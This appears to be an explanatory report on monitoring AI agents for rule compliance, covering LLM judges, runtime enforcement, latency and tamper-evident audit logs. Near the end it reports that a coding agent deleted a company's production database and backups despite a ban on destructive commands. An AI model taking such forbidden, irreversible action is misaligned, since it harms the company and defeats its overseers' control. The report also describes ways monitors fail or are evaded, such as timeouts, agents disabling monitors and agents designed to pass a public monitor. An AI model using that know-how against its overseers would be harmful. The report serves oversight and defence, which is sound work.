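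A judge can also reach the right verdict without using the rule, because the text resembles other bad examples. *LPG* (2026), a paper on small rule-checking models, tests for this by taking 30% of the unsafe DynaBench examples, deleting the rules each one broke, and changing the correct answer to "safe". A model that still answers "unsafe" is judging by the content of the text instead of the rules. The shop could similarly delete its erasure rule and check whether the judge still flags the reply about the courier.

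### Expert rules in RvLLM

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, combined a language model as labeller with logical rules written by experts. In their system, RvLLM, each rule states that some conditions imply others, and each condition has a description in plain English. Their example comes from Singapore's rail regulations:

InRailway(x) → ¬ChewGum(x)

In words, a person x who is on railway premises must not chew gum. RvLLM checks a text in four steps:

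1. A language model lists the people and things in the text and decides whether each condition is true, false or unknown for them. In a story about Alex, who chews gum on a train next to a stranger, "chews gum" is true for Alex and unknown for the stranger.
2. A program rewrites the rules in a standard form, with a list of conditions on the left and a single conclusion on the right.
3. The program applies every rule whose conditions are true and adds the conclusion to its list of facts. If a fact is now both true and false, it reports an inconsistency. The rule implies that Alex isn't chewing gum, which contradicts the label.
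4. If the program has derived a new fact without finding a contradiction, it turns the fact into a question for the model under test. An answer that contradicts the derived fact reveals an error.

The last step can expose wrong answers in arithmetic. Suppose a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. An expert has supplied the rule that multiplying both numbers by the same positive number preserves their order, so the answer implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM queries the model on whether 151.2 is greater than 152. If the model answers no, it has contradicted its first answer.

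In the first of three tests, 13 models checked 304 short scenarios for breaches of the rail regulations, and 280 of the scenarios contained one. A research scientist spent three days writing 31 of the 53 regulations as rules. Adding RvLLM raised the share of breaches that the models found by 16 to 50 percentage points. GPT-4.1's share, for instance, rose from 58% to 81%.

The design of the comparison explains part of this gain. The researchers counted a breach as found if either the model or RvLLM reported it, so adding RvLLM could never lower the detection rate or raise the share of safe scenarios judged correctly. That share fell for six of the models, most sharply for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 100% to 83%. That drop is a difference of four scenarios out of only about two dozen, so the test gives only a rough idea of the false alarm rate.

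In the second test, each model answered 100 questions that involved comparing pairs of numbers. RvLLM failed on every question with the smallest Qwen model because that model, which also served as the labeller, couldn't extract the facts. Across the other 12 models, RvLLM detected 118 of the 122 wrong answers in the cases it could process. It also reported 14 inconsistencies where the model's original answer was right.

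In the third test, models tried to solve 40 inequalities from school examinations, and experts wrote rules for three common mistakes. One small Qwen model got 23 wrong. RvLLM caught 12 of these errors with DeepSeek-V3 as its labeller, but only 5 with a weaker labeller. The rules and solutions were the same, so the difference came from the labelling. The rules covered only 15 of the 23 errors, so even a perfect labeller would have missed the other 8.

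Zhang and colleagues say that their rule language can't express more complex constraints. For example, it has no operators for time. To write the erasure rule in it, the shop would have to define a condition such as "mentions data after an erasure request", and the labeller would have to work out the order of events.

### How the VFM answers many questions at once

Pitis and colleagues built the VFM (Verifier Foundation Model) to check one reply or tool call against hundreds of written criteria. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" The VFM works in three steps:

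1. It processes the conversation and the text under review once, and keeps the intermediate results in memory.
2. It attaches each criterion to this shared text as a separate branch. Calculations for a branch can use the shared text and the branch's own words, but not the other criteria.
3. At the end of each branch, a small output layer calculates the probabilities of three verdicts: yes, no and not applicable.

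The branches are isolated, so the verdict on one criterion doesn't depend on how many others the deployer asks about or in what order. An auditor who doubts a verdict can therefore rerun that criterion alone.

Sharing the text also saves computation. Checking a 4,000-token conversation against 1,000 criteria of 32 tokens each would mean processing about 4 million tokens if each criterion were a separate request. The VFM processes 36,000 (4,000 for the conversation and 32,000 for the criteria). In a test of about this size, the version with 4 billion parameters took 1.81 seconds on one H100, a common data-centre processor.

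Other labellers can also keep the conversation in memory. The researchers estimate that an ordinary model of the same size would then take 6.8 seconds. In their tests on software designed for serving many requests, an ordinary judge that answered with a single token was as fast as the VFM.

The verdict "not applicable" prevents some false alarms. For example, the question "Does the response disclose that it is AI-generated?" makes sense for a chat with a customer but not for data sent between programs. However, the VFM also gives this verdict when the question applies but the trace contains too little information to answer it. A person may need to review these cases, whereas a monitor can ignore a rule that doesn't apply. Pitis and colleagues suggest checking preconditions as separate criteria to tell the two apart.

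The researchers built the VFM by training the open-weight model Qwen3-4B on CriteriaBank, a collection of 394,000 examples labelled by other language models. When three of the researchers checked 69 items blind, the labels matched the human majority on 88% of them. The VFM then needed finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task at hand. Without it, one version scored only 68% on the governance test described below. A shop that wanted to use the VFM would probably have to label some of its own conversations first.

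### Results on constructed tests

The governance test contains 52 criteria from five sets of rules, including the transparency duties in the EU AI Act and the GDPR. The finetuned VFM was right 88.8% of the time on conversations about the three sets it had trained on, compared with 83.9% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4.

This comparison gives the VFM an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the conversations and their labels together, using detailed conditions for when each rule applies. The VFM could learn these conditions from its training examples, but GPT-5.4 was given only the questions. On conversations from two new fields, which added criteria from two rule sets that weren't in the VFM's training examples, the VFM's lead shrank to 2.2 points (77.7% against 75.5%).

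DynaBench has 543 dialogues, each with about 14 rules, and a labeller must decide whether the agent broke any of them. The VFM scored an F1 of 0.885, compared with 0.731 for the larger DynaGuard model. Gemma 4 26B, a larger open-weight model from Google, scored 0.922 when it read all the rules and reasoned in writing before answering.

Combining the two gave the best result. The VFM picked the three rules the agent had most likely broken, and Gemma checked only those, which raised F1 to 0.946. In every dialogue with a violation, the broken rule was among the three. With three random rules instead, Gemma's F1 fell to 0.675. The combination helped most with long lists of rules and was slightly worse than Gemma alone when the list produced ten questions or fewer.

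The table below shows how the VFM did on violations, including those in the insurance calls discussed next. Where the percentages of violations found and passed don't add up to 100%, the VFM marked the rest not applicable.

| Test | Share of VFM alerts that were correct | Violations the VFM found | Violations the VFM passed | Larger judge: correct alerts / violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
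| Governance | 84% | 87% | 6% | GPT-5.4: 83% / 78% |
| Governance, new fields | 77% | 73% | 11% | GPT-5.4: 77% / 76% |
| DynaBench | 83% | 95% | 5% | Gemma 4 26B: 96% / 89% |
| Insurance calls | 82% | 75% | 19% | GPT-5.4: 60% / 86% |

### Results on real insurance calls

Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026), in *INSURE-Dial*, published transcripts of 50 real calls in which an AI voice agent phoned American insurers to ask whether a patient's plan covered certain drugs. They chose the calls from more than 20,000 to cover a range of outcomes and complexity. Two trained annotators labelled every call and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

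Some rules concern how the agent got the information. The procedure requires the agent to ask whether a plan is active, so if the insurer's representative mentions this before the agent asks, the agent has the information but has broken the procedure. Other rules apply only under certain conditions. For example, the agent has no reason to ask about coverage if the insurer can't find the patient's record.

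Pitis and colleagues turned the annotations into 417 questions and finetuned three 4-billion-parameter models on synthetic calls. The models' accuracy ranged from 83% to 87%. The highest-scoring model was trained only on this task, without CriteriaBank, so the general training didn't help here. GPT-5.4 scored 75% when asked one question at a time and 84% when it filled in a form covering the whole call.

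These accuracy figures obscure a serious weakness: the finetuned models judged 19% to 26% of violations to be compliant. Violations were the right answer to only about a fifth of the questions, so missing them had a limited effect on overall accuracy.

Most of the VFM's false passes also had a confidence of at least 90%. This undermines the common safeguard of accepting the labeller's high-confidence verdicts and sending the rest to a person. The VFM alone flagged at least one violation in 84.7% of the calls that contained any. Having people review the 30% of calls with the most uncertain verdicts would raise this only to 87.4%. To catch every call with a violation, people would have to review all the calls in which the VFM flagged none.

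Fifty calls from one kind of business can't establish a general error rate. But they are the only real conversations in these tests of compliance rules, and the VFM missed a larger share of violations in them than in any of the constructed tests. Pitis and colleagues conclude that the VFM is suited to monitoring and to flagging cases for review, but isn't reliable enough to enforce rules on its own.

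### Splitting regulations into questions

Somebody usually has to split a regulation into narrower questions before a labeller can check it, because a question like "Does this response comply with financial law?" is too broad to answer from a transcript.

That can take many questions. Pitis and colleagues estimated over 2,000 rules for New York's MyCity chatbot, which advised businesses on city rules. They first asked a language model to list the relevant legal frameworks. One attempt produced 21, and repeated attempts produced 141. They then had the model list the provisions in a random sample of 30 frameworks, which averaged about 15 each. Multiplying 141 by 15 gives roughly 2,100 rules.

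Because a model did the counting, this is an estimate of scale, not a legal inventory. The exercise also showed how easily rules are missed, since the single attempt overlooked five areas of law in which journalists had already caught the chatbot giving wrong advice.

At the pace of the scientist who wrote the Singapore rail rules, one person would need about 200 working days to write 2,100 rules. Companies will be tempted to let a language model write the questions instead, as Pitis and colleagues did for DynaBench. Splitting each rule into separate questions, rather than asking one question per rule, raised the F1 of an earlier version of their verifier from 0.727 to 0.850 but lowered Gemma's from 0.922 to 0.807. A deployer should therefore test each labeller with the form of the rules it will receive.

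Splitting can also change what a rule means:

- Conditions can disappear. When the researchers labelled governance examples without seeing when each rule applied, they often chose "not applicable" where the benchmark recorded a violation. Most of these disagreements disappeared once they had the conditions.
- Links between rules can disappear. The VFM judges every criterion separately, so another program has to combine the verdicts if one duty depends on another. It could serve as TRAC's labeller, for instance, and leave the order of events to the formula.
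- Vague duties can become weaker. One instruction in Claude's system prompt says that in ambiguous cases Claude tries to ensure that the person is happy and approaching things in a healthy way. The corresponding question asks only whether the response makes "some attempt" to do so.

Some questions can't be answered from the text alone. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) presents a test set of 60 violations and 60 safe cases in which the material visible to the agent doesn't openly reveal the policy problem. Suppose the shop's agent emails an order list to a supplier's employee who changed jobs last week. The email looks normal, so a labeller would need an up-to-date list of contacts to find the breach.

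### How small error rates add up

A long session gives a labeller many chances to make a mistake. If each of n labels has an independent probability p of being wrong, the probability of at least one wrong label is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A session with 25 messages and two facts to check in each requires 50 labels. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

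Labelling errors are rarely independent. If the labeller misreads a certain dialect, its errors may all fall in the same few sessions. With 50 labels per session, an error rate of 1% per label could affect anywhere from 1% of sessions, if every label in those sessions is wrong, to 50%, if no two errors fall in the same session. Some wrong labels also leave the verdict unchanged, such as a false "customer data mentioned" label before any erasure request. A deployer therefore needs to measure errors per session as well as per label.

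Errors can build up quickly over a session. Shang and colleagues ran their trained judge on complete recorded sessions that averaged about 15 tool calls. The judge checked each call, then reviewed its flags and dropped those it couldn't confirm. It still flagged 12 of the 18 compliant sessions. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of about 7% per call would produce this result.

When violations are rare, most alerts are false, as with activation probes. Suppose the shop's agent handles a million sessions, of which 100 break the erasure rule. The monitor detects 80% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of compliant sessions:

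- true alerts: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- false alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- missed violations: 20

Only one alert in 126 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%.

Benchmark scores can hide this problem because about half of the cases in a typical test contain violations. On DynaBench, 83% of the VFM's alerts were correct, but its results imply that it also flagged about 19% of the compliant dialogues. At that rate, it would raise roughly 190,000 false alerts in the shop's million sessions. The shop could reduce these by setting a higher alert threshold, but it would then miss more violations.

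### What review and sampling can repair

A second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose a stronger model or a person reviews all 10,079 alerts, confirms 95% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves 76 real alerts and about 100 false ones, which a small compliance team could investigate. These figures hold only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. If both are language models that mistake the shop's own address for a customer's, the second will confirm the first one's error.

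Reviewing alerts can't recover the 20 violations that never raised one, so the shop has to check sessions that the monitor passed. Random sampling works poorly here because the missed violations are so rare. If reviewers read 10,000 of the roughly 990,000 sessions without an alert, they would have only about an 18% chance of finding any of the 20.

The shop could still use the sample to put an upper limit on the number of misses. If the sample is random and accurate reviewers find no violations in 10,000 sessions, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000, or fewer than about 300 missed violations. That limit is far above the actual 20, but an auditor can check how the shop calculated it. For frequent violations, such as those in the insurance calls, a much smaller sample would give a useful estimate.

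The shop would find more of the missed violations if it focused its review on sessions where a breach is possible. The rule protects only customers who have asked for erasure, and there may be a few thousand such customers in a million sessions. If the shop used its labeller to select the sessions, it would overlook the requests that the labeller had already missed. A list of deleted accounts from the customer database would be a better starting point because it doesn't depend on the labeller, although it would omit requests that nobody carried out.

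## Can a monitor stop a violation before it happens?

A monitor can prevent a violation only if it receives the event before it takes effect and can stop it. Computer scientists call this enforcement, as opposed to detection. Mistakes matter more for an enforcing monitor, because a false alarm stops a customer from getting a reply or refund they should have had, rather than just taking up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

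### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. A rule of this type meets three conditions:

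- Each run either obeys or breaks the rule on its own. A rule that the shop's agent must offer refunds equally often to men and women fails this condition, because it compares many conversations.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
- Every breach shows up after a finite number of steps.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The shop's erasure rule has the same structure, because it forbids mentioning a customer's data after the customer has requested erasure. A halting monitor can therefore enforce the rule, provided the labels are correct.

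In another of his examples, a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. For the same reason, halting the shop's agent can't enforce a rule that it must eventually answer every refund request.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. If the shop promises to delete data within 30 days and fails to, the breach on day 31 is definite and permanent, but no monitor can stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit. Basin (2012) refined this result by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop's monitor can prevent the agent's tool calls and replies, but it can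 only observe the customer's messages and the passing of time.

### What a monitor gains by editing

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described monitors that can also suppress an action or insert a new one. Their *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) set two requirements for such a monitor. It must be sound, meaning the actions it outputs always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning it doesn't change the effect of runs that were already compliant. A monitor that blocked every reply would enforce the erasure rule soundly but not transparently.

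An editing monitor can enforce more rules than a halting monitor because it can hold actions back. Suppose a shop requires a matching entry in its accounts for every refund, and its agent issues the refund first. The run breaks the rule until the agent makes the entry. A halting monitor must either block the refund or risk the session ending before then. An editing monitor can hold the refund until the agent requests the entry, then release both.

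Ligatti and colleagues prove that editing monitors can enforce nearly all rules in a class they call infinite renewal properties. Roughly, an endless run satisfies such a rule if it keeps returning to a compliant state. The class includes every safety property and some other rules.

Their model treats a program's attempted actions as a fixed sequence, but a language-model agent usually waits for a tool's result before it chooses its next action. If the monitor holds back a refund, it has to return some result to the agent, such as "refund pending". The agent might then wait forever or issue the refund again, so developers would need to test how it reacts.

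### Possible responses and their costs

A deployer has more options than halting the agent:

| Response | Example in the shop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuse an email and return an error to the agent | The task may fail, or the agent may try another route |
| Redact | Remove "12 Mill Lane" from the reply | The reply may stop making sense, and the software must find the exact words |
| Sample again | Generate five new replies and choose the safest | Five more generations, all of which may break the rule |
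| Restate the rule in the prompt | Remind the model not to mention this customer's data | Another generation, and the model may ignore the reminder |
| Use another model | Give the step to a model that puts the rules first | A second model or prompt to maintain, and possibly worse service |
| Ask a person | Have an employee approve a refund | A wait of minutes or hours, and careless approvals if there are too many requests |
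| End the session | Close the chat and give the customer a phone number | An unfinished task, perhaps halfway through a change |

Sampling again, restating the rule and changing the model all produce new text, which needs its own check. The shop could try one of these once and block the reply if the new version also fails. It should log the rejected version as well as the final one, so that an auditor can tell how often the agent generated replies that broke the rule.

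### TRAC's predictive version

Alamdari and colleagues tested three of these responses in a version of TRAC that estimates the risk of a violation before each step:

1. The model generates several possible continuations of the session.
2. TRAC labels each continuation and checks it against the formula.
3. The share of continuations that contain a violation within three steps is the estimated risk.
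4. If the risk reaches a chosen threshold, TRAC intervenes. Otherwise, the agent's own output goes ahead.

A small sample can miss a rare violation. If the true risk is 5%, ten sampled continuations will all look safe about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

The researchers compared three interventions with no intervention:

- Resampling generates five outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
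- Injection adds the remaining formula to the prompt in plain English and tells the model to double-check that it complies.
- Switching uses the same model with a different prompt, which lists the rules but leaves out the task.

They ran each method 40 times in each of three simulated environments similar to those in their test of auditors. The agents received the rules at every step. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate. The researchers also report no significant loss in task performance. The paper shows both results only in charts and doesn't state the threshold.

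This is moderate evidence that prediction helps, but a deployer wouldn't know in advance which of the three interventions would work for its model. The researchers also chose models that could follow the task but whose violations weren't rare, so a stronger model would probably have less room for improvement.

The method has another weakness in customer service. The sampled continuations contain no new input, so they show what the agent might do if left alone, but not what it would say if the customer next asked where the last parcel went. They also lack real tool results, which often determine what an agent does next.

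The published algorithm also doesn't guarantee compliance, because when it intervenes, it doesn't check that the replacement output obeys the rule before using it. C-Trace, the 2026 system for data-protection rules, is stricter because it checks every event before letting it through.

### A written rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules that consist of a trigger, a check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent with access to a bank account to send $100 to Bob:

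```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger activates the rule when the agent is about to make a transfer. The check calls a short program that looks up whether the recipient is a verified family member, and the exclamation mark means "not". If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead. If Bob is a new employee, the agent pauses until the user approves or cancels. Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider its plan.

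AgentSpec has no operators such as "always" or "until". But a check can read the whole run so far, so the shop could write one that searches for an earlier erasure request.

Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. The share flagged rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw, which fits the paper's headline figure of over 90%.

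The researchers wrote the rules for these same 25 categories, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express known risks but gives little evidence about risks that nobody has foreseen.

In a second test, an agent controlled a robotic arm. Without AgentSpec, it carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

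The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs in cases that o1 hadn't seen. For the robotic arm, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would also stop the robot from watering a houseplant. A person should therefore review such rules before they can block anything.

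### How much time checking takes

AgentSpec took an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate its checks for the coding agent and 1.11 milliseconds for the robotic arm. The agents' runs lasted 25.4 and 9.82 seconds on average, so the delay was negligible. But these figures exclude the time it takes a person to answer or a model to reconsider its plan.

A labeller that is a language model takes much longer than a check in ordinary code. The table below gives a time budget for one step, in which the shop's agent books a courier. The times for the agent's model, the labeller and the tool are assumptions. The time for the code check is close to AgentSpec's, and the time for the formula is based on C-Trace's.

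| Part of the step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The model writes the tool call | 2,000 |
| Code checks the typed fields | 3 |
| The labeller reads the free text | 400 |
| The monitor updates the formula | Less than 1 |
| The tool books the courier | 300 |
| Total | About 2,700 |

Checking adds about 0.4 seconds to a step that would otherwise take 2.3. If the agent makes three tool calls and then takes 2 seconds to write a reply, checking all four steps raises the customer's wait from 8.9 to 10.5 seconds.

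The shop can shorten this wait by running tools that only read data during the labeller's check. Looking up an order changes nothing, so the software can start the lookup immediately and withhold the result until the check is complete. It still has to wait for the check before sending an email or issuing a refund.

Predicting three further steps at two seconds each adds six seconds, even if the model generates all the continuations at the same time. Ten continuations of three steps each require 30 extra generations for every real step. The shop might reserve prediction for a few high-risk situations, such as sessions in which the customer has already asked for erasure.

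### Replies that appear word by word

Most chatbots stream their replies, displaying each word as soon as the model generates it. A monitor then has to allow or block the beginning of a sentence before the model has generated the rest. For example, "A courier can collect the jacket from" is harmless, but the address that follows is a breach. Software can delete the address from the screen afterwards, but the customer may have already read it.

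The safest solution is to hold back the whole reply until the labeller has checked it, but this loses the main benefit of streaming. At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token reply would take four seconds to generate, so the customer would see nothing for at least that long.

The shop could instead release one sentence at a time. A 20-token sentence takes 0.4 seconds to generate, and the labeller could check it while the model writes the next one. The customer would wait about 0.8 seconds for the first sentence. But a sentence that looks harmless alone can become part of a breach. If the agent writes "I can't repeat your address" and then "but it rhymes with Hill Lane", the monitor can withhold only the second sentence, because the first has already been released.

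An agent's software normally waits for the complete tool call before it runs the tool, so a monitor can check all the fields first.

### When the monitor itself fails

A labeller can crash, lose its network connection or take too long to answer, so the deployer has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without a verdict. The system fails closed if it stops and fails open if it carries on.

Schneider's result is a reason to fail closed for rules about things that must never happen, because preventing more actions can't break such a rule. But an agent that does nothing doesn't help customers, and if the monitor fails between a refund and its entry in the accounts, stopping leaves the accounts wrong. For the shop, a reasonable compromise would be to fail closed for refunds, emails and deletions, and to fail open for order lookups. Replies to customers who have asked for erasure should also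 wait.

The software should treat a timeout like a crash. If it allows any tool call that the labeller hasn't judged within two seconds, an attacker could get a forbidden call through by making the text too long to judge in time. The log should also record when the monitor was down and which actions went ahead during that time, so an auditor doesn't mistake unchecked sessions for compliant ones.

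Schneider adds that the monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor or its input. An agent that can edit files and run commands could switch off a monitor on the same machine, perhaps by accident while fixing an error. The monitor should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use.

### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

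The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway, the cloud provider, let a single request erase the data without confirmation. The backups were stored with the live data, so the same request erased them too. The agent could reach the production system from the test environment because its access token had broad permissions. Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

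A log audit could have identified the request precisely, but only after the data was gone. A live alert would have helped little, since hardly anyone could read it and intervene within nine seconds. A check before the request was sent would have needed only a few milliseconds to recognise a deletion, and could then have asked a person for approval. Companies rarely delete whole databases, so asking every time would cause few interruptions.

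The check also has to cover every route to the deletion. An agent that can run commands may be able to delete a database through a dedicated tool, a script or a direct request to the cloud provider. Schneider warns that a rule against an operation works only if its author has identified all the ways to perform it. A check in the provider's system is more reliable because all these routes lead there. The provider could also hold each deletion for 24 hours, much as an editing monitor holds back a refund, so that an alert read the next morning would still be in time to stop it.

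## How can an outsider know that the records are true and complete?

After an incident like the PocketOS deletion, investigators depend on logs from the companies involved, and those companies may have reasons to want the logs to look different. An outsider who relies on such a log has to believe four separate claims:

- Nobody has changed the records since the software wrote them.
- No records are missing.
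- The model named in the records produced the replies.
- The monitor named in the records ran and returned the verdicts.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. In the online shop, an employee could replace "12 Mill Lane" in a stored reply or delete the whole session. The model supplier could use a cheaper model than the one in the contract. The shop could switch off its monitor during the Christmas rush and fill in "no violation" afterwards.

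### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log that works this way. An auditor's program recomputes every hash from the start and reports the first record whose hash doesn't match. If an employee edits the address in record 3, h(3) no longer matches, and correcting h(3) creates a mismatch at record 4.

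An employee with full access can recompute every hash from record 3 onwards, and the chain will look valid. Deleting the newest records also leaves a valid but shorter chain. To detect either change, somebody outside the shop must already hold a copy of a later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that makes the latest hash available so the operator can put it in a public log or in storage that doesn't permit changes. If the shop sent its latest hash to its auditor every hour, the hashes would total about 280 kilobytes a year, and staff would have at most an hour to alter a record undetected.

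An older method protects existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the logging computer. According to *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable chat transcripts, Schneier and Kelsey combined a hash chain with a secret key that changes over time. The computer authenticates an entry with the current key, derives the next key from it with a one-way function, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and can't use it to forge the morning's entries. The method helps little if the company running the computer is under suspicion, because it could have kept copies of the old keys. Amazon's CloudTrail, which provides hashes for checking cloud logs, has a similar weakness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that customers have to trust Amazon as the operator, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

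Chats can also branch, because a user can edit an earlier question and continue from there. *VCT* therefore treats each question and its answer as one unit, links each unit to the one before it, and keeps a final hash for every branch.

A tamper-evident log can allow personal data to be erased, even though deleting a whole record breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the text and includes only a hash of it in the chain. When the retention period ends, the software deletes the encrypted text but keeps the row, so the chain still verifies. The remaining hash could reveal a short text such as an address, because anyone could hash every address in town and look for a match. The shop can prevent this by adding random data to the text before hashing it, then deleting that data when it deletes the text.

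### Merkle trees and independent witnesses

To check one record against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every record after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The software hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains.

A log with 1,048,576 records (2 to the power of 20) has 20 levels of pairing. To prove that the reply about the courier is in the log, the shop supplies the record and, for each level, the one hash that the auditor needs to complete the pair. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first supplied hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash until the twentieth step produces the root. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes, and the auditor doesn't see any other customer's messages.

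The best-known precedent is Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached a genuine website, so an authority that issues a false certificate could help someone impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public Merkle logs, which now cover billions of them, according to *Right to History* (2026). These logs offer inclusion proofs, which are the 20-hash proofs described above, and consistency proofs. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains every record from an older version, in the same order, with new records added only at the end.

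A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the regulator. Each log would grow correctly, and both readers would receive valid proofs. They would discover the deception only by comparing the root hashes of their logs.

Independent witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness signs a new root only if a consistency proof connects it to the last root the witness signed. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept a root only if it has at least three signatures. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The operator therefore can't show different logs to different readers without a dishonest or faulty witness. The shop could use this system without publishing any conversations, because the witnesses need only hashes.

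### Events that never reached the log

These methods protect a record only once it is in the log. If the shop's agent sent 1,050,000 replies and the software recorded 1,048,576 of them, the Merkle tree would still verify, with no sign of the missing 1,424. The cause may be an oversight rather than fraud, as with the overnight email script that bypasses a gateway.

An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records that somebody else keeps:

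- The model supplier's bill may show how many requests the shop made or how many tokens it used. A difference reveals that records are missing but not what they contained.
- The courier's bookings, the email service's list of sent messages and the bank's list of refunds should each match a tool call in the log.
- The shop could give customers a signed receipt with the hash of each reply and its position in the log. A customer with a complaint could then show that a record is missing or that its text differs from what they received.

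The receipts also address false records. The shop could send the customer one reply and log a different, harmless one, and a hash chain would then protect the false record.

The shop can also require the agent's actions to be recorded before they are carried out. If the email service rejected any message without proof that it was already in the log, the agent couldn't send an unrecorded email through that service. Regular entries confirming that the recorder is running would help an auditor distinguish a night with no activity from one when the recorder was down.

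These measures show that a log agrees with certain other records. None of them proves that the log is complete, because conversations that left no other record can still be missing.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

A hash chain doesn't show which software wrote the log. Some processors can provide evidence of this through a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to show that a particular monitor ran:

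1. The hardware calculates a hash of the program as it loads. This hash, the measurement, covers the monitor and the code that passes messages through it.
2. The program loads the developer's agent, whose instructions can remain secret.
3. The agent answers a message under the monitor's control, and the program hashes the message and the reply together.
4. The hardware signs both hashes with a protected key, whose certificate comes from the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider. This signed statement is the attestation.
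5. The customer or auditor checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published program, and recomputes the hash of the message and reply.

The researchers altered a line of the monitor's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply in another 100. The check detected every change. Hashes and signatures should guarantee this, so the result mainly shows that the researchers implemented them correctly. The monitor and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE, and creating each attestation took another tenth of a second.

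An attestation doesn't show that the monitor's verdict was right. In one of the tests, the monitor was Llama Guard 3, which detected only 54% of unsafe content, so the other 46% could have passed with a valid attestation. A dishonest developer can also study the public monitor and design an agent that gets past it.

Both Llama Guard and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, ran on other companies' computers, so the attestation covered the code that sent text to them but not the models themselves.

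If an auditor has the complete trace, rerunning the monitor is often simpler than relying on attestation. Attestation adds evidence that the monitor ran before the reply was sent, which matters if the operator claims to block violations rather than find them later.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues applied the same idea to the model itself in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The provider loads the encrypted model into a TEE, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions and code. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model and the test to the result. When customers later use the model, a TEE checks that the model has the same hash and signs a statement linking that hash to the prompt and the reply. The provider doesn't have to show anyone the weights, so this could work for closed models.

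Their prototype was slow because its TEE had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The TEE itself caused little of this slowdown, since the same number of processor cores generated only 2.04 tokens per second without it.

Newer GPUs have a confidential mode of their own, and measurements of the slowdown vary:

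- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100.
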